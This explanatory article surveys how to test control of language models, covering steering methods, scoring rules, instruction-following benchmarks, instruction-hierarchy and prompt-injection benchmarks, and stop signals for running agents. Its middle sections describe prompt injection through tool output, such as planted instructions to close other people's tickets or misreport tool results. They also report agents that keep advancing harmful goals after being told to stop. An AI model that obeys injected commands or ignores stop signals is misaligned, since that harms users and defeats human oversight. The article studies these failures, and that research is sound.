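# How to test whether a large language model can be controlled

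## What controlling a language model means and why testing it differs from testing ability

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and returns another. Developers make one by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until it predicts well, over a huge quantity of writing, which fragment of a word comes next. To answer a question, the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. In a chat product, the prompt usually contains the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation and a system message, in which the company running the product sets out how the model should behave.

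Controlling a language model means getting its output to have a property someone has chosen, such as a length, a tone or a political slant. A control test measures whether the attempt works, how much that property changes, what else changes and how long the effect lasts. Testers have mostly measured ability instead, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves or exam questions it answers correctly.

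*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes three main ways to control a model: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering. Prompting takes the least effort. A user writes an instruction, or puts a few worked examples before the request so that the model continues the pattern. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the finished model further, on examples of the wanted behaviour or with a reward for producing it, which changes the model for everyone who uses that version. Activation steering doesn't change the model's stored numbers. It changes the activations, the temporary values that the model computes while processing a text. To make a model write more formally, a researcher might average its activations on formal texts, subtract the average on informal ones, and add the resulting list of numbers to its activations as it writes. Prompting and fine-tuning are the common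 choices in practice, and activation steering still has trouble outperforming prompting, according to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026).

### One email and the terms for testing it

Suppose a user asks a model to make a chatty email more formal and change nothing else. The control objective is the behaviour or property that someone wants, here a more formal email that is otherwise the same. The control input is whatever they change to get it, here the typed request. They could instead fine-tune the model or add a list of numbers to its computation.

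A tester then needs a readout, a procedure that turns an output into a measured value. For length, one line of code that counts characters will do. Formality is harder, and researchers have used several readouts for it. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, counted parts of speech, each as a percentage of the words in the text:

formality = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

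Chang and colleagues measured formality with a formula based on the idea that informal writing relies on words like "I", "this" and "there", which make sense only to someone who knows the situation. Cheng and colleagues instead used a neural network built to score formality. A third option is an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output. When Chang and colleagues compared an LLM judge with their formula, the two agreed about 73% of the time on whether a rewrite was more or less formal than its source, so a model could pass by one measure and fail by another.

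The last term, the baseline, is the same model's behaviour on the same input without the control input. It matters for the email because models make text more formal even when nobody has asked them to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise 86 student essays from 2021. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, while human revisers of the same essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Both of the models' changes raise the score from the part-of-speech formula. So if a request to fix the typos would also have made the user's email more formal, comparing the rewrite with the original overstates the effect of asking for "more formal". The user can still use that comparison to judge whether the email has become what it should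 be, but a tester needs the baseline to measure what the request contributed.

### Good formal prose that fails the request

Chang and colleagues report a real case similar to the email. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to make a social-media post more formal and easier to read, and to change nothing else. The post began "well this happened last night past midnight". The rewrite began "The aforementioned incident transpired last night, subsequent to the stroke of midnight." The formality score rose from 41.2 to 64.0, but the reading level, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs, also rose, from 6.0 to 13.2, when it should have fallen. Sentence length hardly changed, but the average word grew from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which by itself adds about seven grades.

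This is a single example that the researchers picked to contrast with a retrained model, so it cannot show how often this happens. It does show that the model did not fail for lack of ability. The model has the vocabulary and the grammar, and an examiner marking formal English might pass the text even though it is pompous.

Control over the email's tone could also fail in other ways. The model might make a note to a colleague as formal as a solicitor's letter. It might get the tone right but make the text harder to follow. Or it might change this email exactly as asked but return the next one unchanged.

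### Where control tests and ability benchmarks part

An ability benchmark has the same answer key for everybody. The email has no such key, because how formal it should be depends on the sender and on who will read it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) base *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* on this point, separating what a model can produce from what a user with a particular goal can get it to produce. Anyone testing control therefore has to find out the user's goal or assign one.

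Tests of control also measure how much an instruction changes the output, whereas tests of ability measure only how good the output is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge score outputs from 0 to 4 for how well they expressed a requested quality. With no instruction, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 1.40 on broad sentiment goals, such as high enthusiasm, and 0.00 on narrow ones, such as using the word "hooray". With a plain instruction, it scored 2.87 on the broad goals and 2.57 on the narrow ones. The instruction therefore had a larger effect on the narrow goals, raising their score by 2.57 points compared with 1.47 for the broad goals, even though the broad goals had the higher final score.

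More ability never counts against a model, whereas more formality can. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into a formula. Designers of tests for people often write the chance that someone of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply it climbs. A higher θ always helps. For a tendency, such as caution, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

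P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task, and A rescales the curve, which rises and then falls, so that it peaks at 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5, so an overcautious model errs by taking the first and a reckless one by taking the last. If u goes to infinity, the falling curve drops out and leaves the ability formula, so an ability test is the special case in which a model can't have too much of what is being measured.

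Someone has to decide where the band lies, and that judgment is less certain than the formula suggests. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, had one language model write over 8,000 multiple-choice items, each with an intended band on a scale from −3 to +3, and had a second model estimate the band without seeing the intended one. The estimate matched the intended band at both limits in 30.5% of the items and was within one step at both limits in 83.2%. An instruction like "more formal" is even vaguer, because it gives a direction but no stopping point. That may explain two findings that seem to conflict. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) lists a consistently formal tone among the targets that models reach very easily. Cheng and colleagues asked for a specific level of formality on a numerical scale, and small models overshot it even after feedback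 that gave both the requested score and the score they had produced. Moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction is called miscalibration.

A mathematics test can be marked without regard to how the working is phrased, but a test of control also has to check for side effects, which are changes that nobody requested. Side effects can alter the meaning of a text. In the email, a changed date would do more harm than a missing "Dear". In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, one student wrote of self-driving cars that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Anthropic's Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The change reversed the claim and removed the reason for the student's conclusion that America is not ready for such cars. The models in this experiment also received an expert's comments on each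 essay, which may have led them to change the content. The comments are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models altered the emotional tone of the essays even more without them.

Fine-tuning and activation steering can damage performance on tasks unrelated to formality. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) therefore measures side effects on language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability. It tests general abilities with ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) likewise separates the data that show whether the intended behaviour changed from the data that show whether the model got worse at anything else. A control test can therefore use ability benchmarks to measure how far scores drop from those of the unsteered model.

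A test of control should cover rare requests as thoroughly as common ones. Chang and colleagues point out that users often ask for text that is more formal and longer, but seldom for text that is more formal and shorter, so a benchmark drawn from chat logs will contain few requests of the second kind. A model in which formality and length always rise together would do well on that benchmark, even though users couldn't control the two properties separately. Chang and colleagues therefore sample goals evenly across the range of possibilities, to find out whether a model can change one property without changing the others. A company that wants to know how satisfied its customers will be would do better to weight requests by how often people make them.

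Finally, an average can hide failures on individual emails. Suppose a tester asks a model to raise the formality of 100 emails by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model raises 80 of them by 0.375 and returns 20 unchanged. The average rise is 0.30, but no email rose by the requested amount. An average summarizes an exam fairly because each question samples the same ability, but a user whose email came back unchanged doesn't benefit from the changes to the other 80. A control test therefore has to report how results vary across starting points or, more strictly, check what the model can reach from nearly all of them. Cheng and colleagues define control in the stricter way.

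### What four scoring rules can detect

Chang and colleagues compare four ways of scoring an output against a goal. The example below applies each one to the email, using invented figures. Formality and reading difficulty both run from 0 to 1, and the original email scores 0.3 on both. The user wants to raise formality to 0.6 and keep difficulty at 0.3.

| Rewrite | Formality | Difficulty | Right or wrong | Rank, if the judge prefers formal text | Formality requested minus formality achieved | Distance from the goal |
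|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0.3 | 0.3 | wrong | last | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| As requested | 0.6 | 0.3 | right | joint second | 0 | 0 |
| Overdone | 0.9 | 0.3 | wrong | first | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right tone, harder to read | 0.6 | 0.7 | wrong | joint second | 0 | 0.4 |

Right-or-wrong scoring gives 1 if the output meets the goal and 0 otherwise. It suits mathematics and instructions with a checkable result, such as a 100-word limit. For the email, the good rewrite gets 1 and the three bad ones all get 0, even though they fail in different ways. If the tester loosens the rule to "is it more formal than before?", the overdone version and the one that is harder to read also pass.

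Ranking means judging which of two outputs is better, and developers rely on it when they train models on people's preferences. It needs no numerical target, which helps when the goal is hard to put into numbers. But it doesn't show whether the better output is good enough, and the result depends on what the judge pays attention to. A judge who likes formal prose would rank the overdone email first. Even if a more careful judge ranked the correct one first, the ranking would not record how far the others had missed.

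A one-dimensional score, typical of questionnaires about a model's behaviour, shows the direction and size of an error. It distinguishes the copy, which falls 0.3 short, from the overdone version, which goes 0.3 too far. If a tester averages these signed errors, however, they cancel out and the model appears perfect. The score also misses the harder reading level, which nobody measured.

Distance in several dimensions treats the goal and the output as two points and measures the straight line between them, here with Pythagoras's theorem. Chang and colleagues propose this rule, and it is the only one of the four that shows how badly the hard-to-read version misses. But the untouched copy and the overdone version both score 0.3, so a tester has to break the distance into parts to learn which kind of failure occurred. The result also depends on how the tester scales each property, because the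 scaling sets how much formality is equivalent to one unit of difficulty. And the distance covers only the properties someone chose to include, so a rewrite that moved the meeting from Tuesday to Thursday could still get a perfect score of zero.

### "Steerability" and "controllability"

Researchers define steerability differently, and the differences affect the results. For Vafa and colleagues, it is how well people can guide a model to the best output it can produce. Chang and colleagues define it as the average distance from the goal, so a lower figure means a more steerable model. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as how strongly a short addition to the end of the prompt shifts the output under a fixed procedure, so a model that far overshoots the goal counts as very steerable.

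Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correlate the level of a tendency that a prompt requests with the level they then measure. A correlation shows whether the output rises in step with the request, but it can be high even when the output never reaches the requested level. For example, they asked Meta's Llama 3.2 for seven levels of willingness to make claims about things it does not know, from very reserved to very presumptuous. The correlation was 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, yet the model stayed on the reserved side of the scale even when the prompt asked for presumption.

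Cheng and colleagues use "controllability" in the strict sense from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. A system is controllable over a set of outcomes if the right input can produce any of them from any starting point. Because nobody can try every one, they test only whether this holds for nearly all starting prompts. Xu and colleagues use the word loosely, for how well a model expresses a requested quality while still following instructions and writing fluently.

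From here on, steerability means how well someone can move a model's output to a chosen goal, and each measure of it has its own definition. Controllability has only its strict sense, unless the text notes that a cited work uses the term loosely.

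## Whether instructions are obeyed, and which one prevails when they conflict

The simplest test of control is to give a model a rule that a computer can check, such as "use no commas", and count how often the output obeys it. A few lines of code can check the output, so nobody has to judge it, as they would if the rule were "write formally".

### Rules that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test standard with IFEval, a benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of 25 types of instruction, including word limits, required keywords and answers in a named language. Combining instructions at random would have produced impossible requests, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to remove those. They also had it reword the prompts, because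 a tested model might otherwise do well just by recognizing one phrasing, and then edited the results by hand.

Even rules this simple can be hard to score. Suppose an email has to end with the words "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model prints them in bold. Strict scoring fails the email because the asterisks that mark bold type break an exact match. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the response and passes it if any of them obeys the rule. The program can delete the symbols for bold and italics, the first line, and the last line, and the eight versions cover every combination of these edits, including no edits. Deleting lines removes chatter like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a response that broke the rule. For example, a 110-word reply to a request for at most 100 words passes if its first line has ten words. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement.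 Loose scoring raised the share of prompts GPT-4 obeyed in full only slightly, from 76.89% to 79.30%.

The score also depends on whether success is counted per instruction or per prompt. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 obeyed 83.57% of the individual instructions, but it obeyed every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts. A user who asks for a title, four bullet points and no commas needs the per-prompt figure, because it counts only responses that meet all three requirements.

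The gap between how often a model obeys each rule and how often it obeys all of them widens as rules are added. If a model obeys each of five rules 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it obeys all five in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of its responses. With ten rules the figure is about 60%. If all the failures fell in the same responses, the model would obey all five rules 95% of the time, and if no response broke more than one rule, 75%. Real failures probably cluster to some degree, since Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models got the same easy prompts right and the same hard ones wrong. Because the rate depends on how the failures overlap, it has to be measured by counting the responses that obey every rule.

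IFEval has no baseline for how often a model would satisfy an instruction without being given it. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample answer is about a dozen words long and would surely have been that short without the limit. Satisfying such a rule raises the compliance score but is not evidence of control.

### New rules, and what training on rules does to the answer

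By 2025 even some very small models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 rule types and little else, so they wrote 58 new ones. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires a French word at regular intervals. They added the rules to unpublished requests from real users to make a 300-prompt benchmark called IFBench. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

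Pyatkin and colleagues interpret this gap as overfitting, meaning that the models had learned particular rules rather than the general skill. But they had also chosen the new rules to be hard, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. A smaller experiment of theirs separates the two better, because it kept the rules the same and changed only the numbers in them. For instance, they trained a model on sentence limits between 20 and 40, then tested it on limits between 1 and 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the same range as the test.

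They then tried to teach the skill directly, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for each constraint it met. Starting from an earlier version of Tülu, this raised the IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and the IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. It also lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one failure, the prompt contained a pricing problem about a flower shop and required certain words, some highlighting and a length of at least 972 words. The model repeatedly printed the required words in bold and did not attempt the problem. When the researchers added a reward for answering the actual question, AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6 but IFBench fell back to 30%. Tests of compliance therefore also need to measure whether the model still did the task.

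Scores on IFBench have since risen considerably. In late November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 (Medium) had the top score, 83.3%, on the *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%.

These rankings don't track general ability. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, compared scores on the benchmark with Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability. Three models tied at 57 points on the index, but on IFBench Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 73.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored no more than 58.6%. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers put their training effort into coding and tool use, and that exact rule-following rarely improves as a by-product. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it against the possibility that some developers train on more rules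 of this kind.

### Which instruction should win

In IFEval and IFBench, every rule comes from one person, and the rules are compatible. A deployed model reads text from several sources, whose instructions may conflict. The usual ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, puts the system message first, the user second and tool output last. Tool output is the web page, file, search result or other data that a program returns when the model calls it. Developers rank it lowest because almost anyone can write a web page and hide a command for the model in it, an attack called prompt injection.

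The ranking has exceptions. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) points out that if a company tells its model to respect a permission checker's verdict, the model should do so even though the verdict arrives as tool output. A document does not gain authority merely by claiming to have it.

The control objective in a conflict is that the higher-ranking source prevails, so ignoring the user can be the correct result. To test for it, researchers run the same task twice. In the reference condition the model gets only the higher-ranking instruction. In the conflict condition it also gets a contradictory one from lower down. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, turn the pair into a ratio:

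hierarchy compliance rate = score in the conflict condition / score in the reference condition

A model that scores 90 when given the higher-ranking instruction alone and 45 when another instruction conflicts with it has a rate of 50%. A model that scores 50 and 45 has a rate of 90%, because the conflict lowered its score by only a tenth. The ratio isolates the effect of the conflict, but it makes a model that was poor to begin with look better than it is. Under conflict, the two models obeyed the higher-ranking instruction equally often, and a company choosing between them would want to see both raw scores for each.

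### System message against user

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests conflicts between rules that a program can check. It combines 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as English or French, all capitals or all lowercase, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. For each task and pair, one rule goes in the system message and the other in the user message, and then the two are swapped, which makes 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 cases.

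They used two baselines. To find out whether models could follow the rules at all, they gave each rule on its own. To find out which rule a model preferred when nothing ranked them, they put both in the user's message. The second baseline exposed strong habits. All six models leaned towards lowercase and towards ten or more sentences. Geng and colleagues measured such a lean as

bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

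where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of responses that obey one rule and the other. The size of the bias often exceeded 0.5, which means that a model chose its favourite more than three times as often as the alternative. Without this baseline, a model that always writes in lowercase would seem to respect the system message whenever the system message happened to ask for lowercase.

The table shows what percentage of responses to the short version of the prompts obeyed the rule being tested. In the last column, the system message also included an instruction that the model must always follow the rule.

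| Model (2024) | Rule alone | System rule against user rule | The same, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |

Across all versions of the prompts, the models obeyed single rules 74.8–90.8% of the time. When two rules conflicted, the models obeyed the system message 9.6–45.8% of the time on average. These averages are all below the 50% that a model would score if it ignored rank and always followed the rule it favoured, since each rule appears in the system message half the time. Some of the shortfall comes from responses that obey neither rule, such as a 100-word answer to the length conflict. The rest comes from the models, which tended to follow the user's rule over the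 system's. They rarely mentioned the contradiction. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of responses, and even then it followed the user's rule more often than the system's.

Geng and colleagues got better results when they labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated which should win. Llama 3.1 70B then obeyed the right one 75.8% of the time with that guidance in the system message, and 79.7% with it in the user's message. The model could rank two rules when the text stated the ranking, but it didn't infer the ranking from which message each rule came in. The prompt did contain some of the information needed to do so, since Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, raised obedience on the same cases from under 18% to as much as 92% by amplifying the internal values that a model computes for the system message and damping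 those for the user's. All six models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### User against tool output

A planted command in a web page is harder to test realistically, because the model has to find it. McCauley and colleagues therefore built three simulated workplaces, for a coding agent, a shop assistant and a health support agent. An agent here is a model that can call tools and take several steps on its own. The simulators are stateful, so if the agent closes a support ticket, the ticket stays closed. The researchers put the conflicting instruction in text that the agent must read to do its job, such as a product description. In other scenarios, they supply a fixed tool result so that every model sees the same thing.

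The benchmark has 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 with a conflict and 365 controls without one. McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations five times each. A response passes if it preserves the higher-ranking requirement, whether or not the agent finishes the job. An agent could therefore pass by never opening the poisoned file, but in the simulators the agents made the necessary call in 98.3% of runs. An agent could also pass by refusing to do anything, but in a sample of 10,000 passing responses to tool conflicts, an LLM judge rated 79% as fully completing the user's task and another 17% as substantially completing it. LLM judges also scored part of the main test. A judge can misread which instruction has priority, but these agreed with human labels on all 300 responses that the team compared.

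When instructions didn't conflict, the models passed 96.6% of the control tests for system messages and 98.3% of those for tools. When they did, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time and the user over tool output 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the instruction. Agents resisted 94.0% of planted instructions to close other people's support tickets, but only 45.9% of those to switch language and 45.4% of those to misreport what a tool had returned. Among system-level instructions, models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time.

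Warnings helped some models far more than others. With no warning about tool output, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite passed 31.0% and 31.6% of the tool conflicts. A detailed warning in the system message raised Grok's pass rate to 88.9% and Nova's to 35.2%. In conflicts between the system message and the user, adding instructions to ignore attempts to override the rule raised the average pass rate from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the system message also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the average dropped to 85.0%. A response then had to both keep the rule and recite the refusal to pass, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

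### Conflicts across languages

Moon and colleagues' benchmark, XIH-Bench, varies the languages of two conflicting instructions. Its 78,894 cases cover every combination of English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese for the higher-priority and lower-priority instructions. The instructions conflict over the format of the answer, the task (one source wants a passage translated, the other wants a question about it answered), a persona, or whether to grant access without the right code.

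The 13 models' average compliance rate was highest, at 52.4%, when the higher-priority system message was in English and the user's message was in Hindi. It was lowest, at 41.0%, when the languages were swapped. Twelve of the 13 models did better when the two instructions were in different languages, and the average gain across all 13 was about three percentage points. Moon and colleagues suggest that the change of language helps a model tell the two sources apart, though they didn't test this. Language had little effect on GPT-5, whose compliance rate stayed above 95% throughout.

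XIH-Bench and IH-Benchmark disagree about which conflict is hardest. Moon and colleagues found the lowest compliance when the system message conflicted with the user, at 45.2%, against 60.9% when the user conflicted with tool output. McCauley and colleagues found the reverse. The different formulas don't explain the disagreement, because dividing McCauley's conflict scores by their control scores still gives a higher result for system over user (roughly 88%) than for user over tool (roughly 71%). The larger share of open models in Moon's sample probably doesn't explain it either, because the open models in McCauley's sample show the same order as the rest, at 78.6% and 55.5%.

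The most likely cause is the content of the conflicts. Many of McCauley's planted instructions ask for an addition to the user's task, such as a disclaimer, so an agent can follow them and still do what the user wanted. Moon's instructions contradict each other outright. When the system message says "translate" and the user asks a question, the model can obey the system message only by leaving the question unanswered. Whatever the reason, neither study supports a general claim that models defend one rank of instruction better than another.

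### Why obedience to one instruction predicts so little

Obeying a single instruction shows that a model can follow instructions. When two instructions conflict, the model must also ignore one of them, and its skill at following instructions makes that harder. Moon's language results show this most clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 71.0% of its performance when the higher-ranking instruction was in English, compared with 55.7–59.7% for the other five languages. But when the lower-ranking instruction was in English, it kept only 57.8%, its worst result for any language in that position. English instructions therefore had a stronger effect on the model whether they ranked higher or lower. Qwen3-30B showed a similar pattern with Chinese, in which it is especially strong.

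Comparisons between models also show that a model that follows instructions better is not necessarily better at obeying the right one when they conflict. In Geng's test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed single rules about equally well, at 85.4% and 84.2%, but GPT-4o mini upheld the system message twice as often. Among newer models, Grok 4.20 scored 82.9% on IFBench and GPT-5.4 scored 73.9%, but Grok passed only 61.2% of McCauley's tool conflicts, while GPT-5.4 passed 97.2%. GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning setting on IFBench, which if anything should have raised its score there. Someone who used the IFBench ranking to choose a model for an agent that reads strangers' emails would have picked the wrong one.

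A model's performance on one kind of instruction conflict helps predict its performance on another, but not reliably. Across the 32 configurations, scores on the two halves of IH-Benchmark had a correlation of 0.83. Grok 4.20 is an exception to this pattern, because it upheld the system message against the user 92.7% of the time.

### Stopping an agent that has already started

An instruction to stop creates a conflict because it contradicts a task the agent is already carrying out. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should test for this separately from alignment, by which they mean training a model to follow human preferences and safety rules. They call the property "controllability", using the term more loosely than control theory does. A system is controllable in their sense if people can halt, override, redirect or restrict it while it is running, and if it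 works normally when nobody intervenes.

Li and colleagues argue that alignment shapes what a model tends to do, whereas a stop signal matters most when that tendency is mistaken or in dispute. A model can behave well in nearly every conversation and still carry on after someone with authority tells it to stop. One objection is that a well-aligned model would defer to that person, so failing to stop is just a failure of alignment. Li and colleagues reply that alignment and stopping are complementary, and that someone must be able to intervene while alignment remains imperfect. This is a good reason to measure stopping directly, but it doesn't establish that stopping is a separate property. The same training might improve both, so showing that they are separate would require a test that can distinguish them.

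They also answer a second objection, that filters and monitors already provide the control. They point out that these usually inspect one message or action at a time, so a blocked agent can look for another route to the same goal. They concede that a control layer may interrupt useful work.

In one test, an agent built on GPT-5.2 failed to yield in 63% of cases, and in 58 to 59% with added safeguards. These figures don't separate failure to yield from failure to refuse harm, because all the cases involved harmful goals and any response that kept advancing one counted as a failure. An agent that would have refused the job without a stop signal scores as controllable, while one that helps with harmful jobs scores as uncontrollable even if it would drop an ordinary task as soon as anyone told it to.

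Harmless tasks would help distinguish obeying a stop signal from refusing to do harm. Suppose an agent is renaming 500 files and the user tells it to stop after the first 50. Continuing would hurt nobody, so the agent's only failure would be disobeying the instruction to stop. McCauley and colleagues similarly used mostly harmless instructions to separate obedience to rank from general safety training, although they didn't interrupt agents midway. A full test would run harmful and harmless tasks, each with and without a stop signal. The harmful tasks without a signal would measure refusal, and the harmless ones without a signal would show whether the agent still does ordinary work. An agent that refuses every harmful task but renames all 500 files after being told to stop would get a perfect score on Li's measure but fail the test of stopping.

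## What a model can produce and what its users can get from it

In tests of instruction-following, a researcher has already put the rule into words. Ordinary users have to find the words themselves and may not succeed, so a model that obeys nearly every instruction can still fail to give people what they want. Vafa and colleagues measure this loss separately from the loss that occurs because the model can't produce what the user wants.

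### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose a user could score every possible output for how well it suits their purpose. Let B be the score of the best output anyone or anything could make, M the score of the best output this model can make, and U the score of the output the user actually obtained. Then

B − U = (B − M) + (M − U)

The left side is the user's total loss. B − M is the producibility gap, the part that only a more capable model could recover. M − U is the steerability gap, the part lost because the user didn't get the model to produce its best output.

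A user wants a slogan. The best conceivable slogan scores 10, the best the model can write scores 9, and the user ends up with one that scores 5. The 5-point loss is a producibility gap of 1 plus a steerability gap of 4. If the developer raised the model's best from 9 to 10 and the user still got a 5, the total loss would be the same and the steerability gap would grow to 5. A rival model whose best slogan scores 8, but whose users get a 7, would serve this user better, although it would rank lower on an ability benchmark.

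Nobody can fill in these numbers for real users, because the scores are in the user's head and finding M would mean searching through everything the model could write.

### The reproduction test

Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by using one of the model's own outputs as the goal. They sample an output from the model, show it to a person, and ask that person to get the same model to reproduce it as closely as possible. Other people then rate how closely the result matches the original.

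In this test, an output's score is the negative of its distance from the goal. The goal itself scores 0, the highest possible score, so B = 0. The model has already produced the goal, so M = 0 too, and the producibility gap is 0. If the person's result is at distance d from the goal, then U = −d, and the steerability gap is 0 − (−d) = d. The raters' judgment of the match therefore measures the steerability gap directly. If the goal were a photograph from a magazine, a poor match might only mean that the model couldn't draw it.

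The main study used ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. For 554 goal images, 277 people wrote five prompts each and saw the resulting image after every prompt. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They would have been very satisfied with 10% and very unsatisfied with 27%. They judged the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no progress.

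Some of the failures came from the model. Raters also compared each person's first prompt with the goal and with the image the model had made from it. In 54% of cases the prompt fit the goal better than it fit the image, so the person had described the goal reasonably well and the model had drawn something else. By the fifth prompt the figure was 62%.

The guarantee that the goal is attainable depends on the seed, a number that determines the random noise an image model starts from. The same prompt with a new seed gives a different image. The people in the study didn't know the goal's seed, so even someone who guessed the original caption word for word would have got a different picture. The measured gap therefore includes some distance that better prompting would not remove. Generating new images from the original caption and rating them against the goal would show how much. In a follow-up,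 people could choose seeds as well as prompts. Their results were no closer on average, but they had no way of knowing which of some four billion seeds to pick.

### Rewriting headlines

Vafa and colleagues had each language model rewrite a news headline in a particular style and used the result as the goal. Participants saw both headlines and had five attempts at instructing the model to turn the original into the goal. They could not use words that were in the goal but not in the original, because otherwise they could have told the model to repeat the goal. The study had 62 participants, 118 goals and five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Gemini Flash.

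Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the headlines, but that is a strict standard. The average rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4, near the midpoint, which suggests the results were mediocre rather than terrible. The five models' averages ranged from 2.48 to 2.65, too close together to rank the models. Raters preferred the last attempt to the first 47% of the time, about what chance would give.

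In one task, the user had to get the model to turn the headline "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution" without writing the words "critical", "analysis" or "Sopranos". The user asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the model's first attempt was fairly close, since it contained "Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination". The user then asked the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice, apparently as a hint at "Sopranos". By the fifth attempt the headline was "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", which no longer mentioned a critical analysis.

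Outside the experiment, that user would have typed "mention *The Sopranos*". The study therefore exaggerates the difficulty for people who know which words they want. It better represents people who would recognize the right tone but can't name it.

### How much of the improvement is learning?

In the image study, people's best attempts were 23% more similar to the goal than their first, as measured by DreamSim, a neural network that imitates human judgments of similarity. This gain doesn't show that people learned how to prompt the model, because the best of five attempts usually beats the first even without any learning. If all five were equally likely to turn out well, the first would be the best only one time in five.

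Vafa and colleagues therefore added a control. They took 100 of the five-prompt sequences, gave GPT-4o only the first prompt from each, and told it to write four more detailed variations. GPT-4o saw neither the goal nor any image. The researchers generated an image from each variation, kept the one most similar to the goal, and measured how much it improved on the person's first attempt, counting zero if it was no better. This blind rewriting achieved 52% of the human improvement with four variations and 87% with 20.

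About half of what looked like learning could therefore have come from varying the prompt and keeping the luckiest result. But GPT-4o had instructions to add detail, which may help with almost any image, so the control doesn't measure luck alone. It also doesn't show that people learned nothing. Average similarity rose from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth, and picking the best attempt can't explain that rise because the averages include every attempt. People may have been learning about the model, or just adding detail as GPT-4o did.

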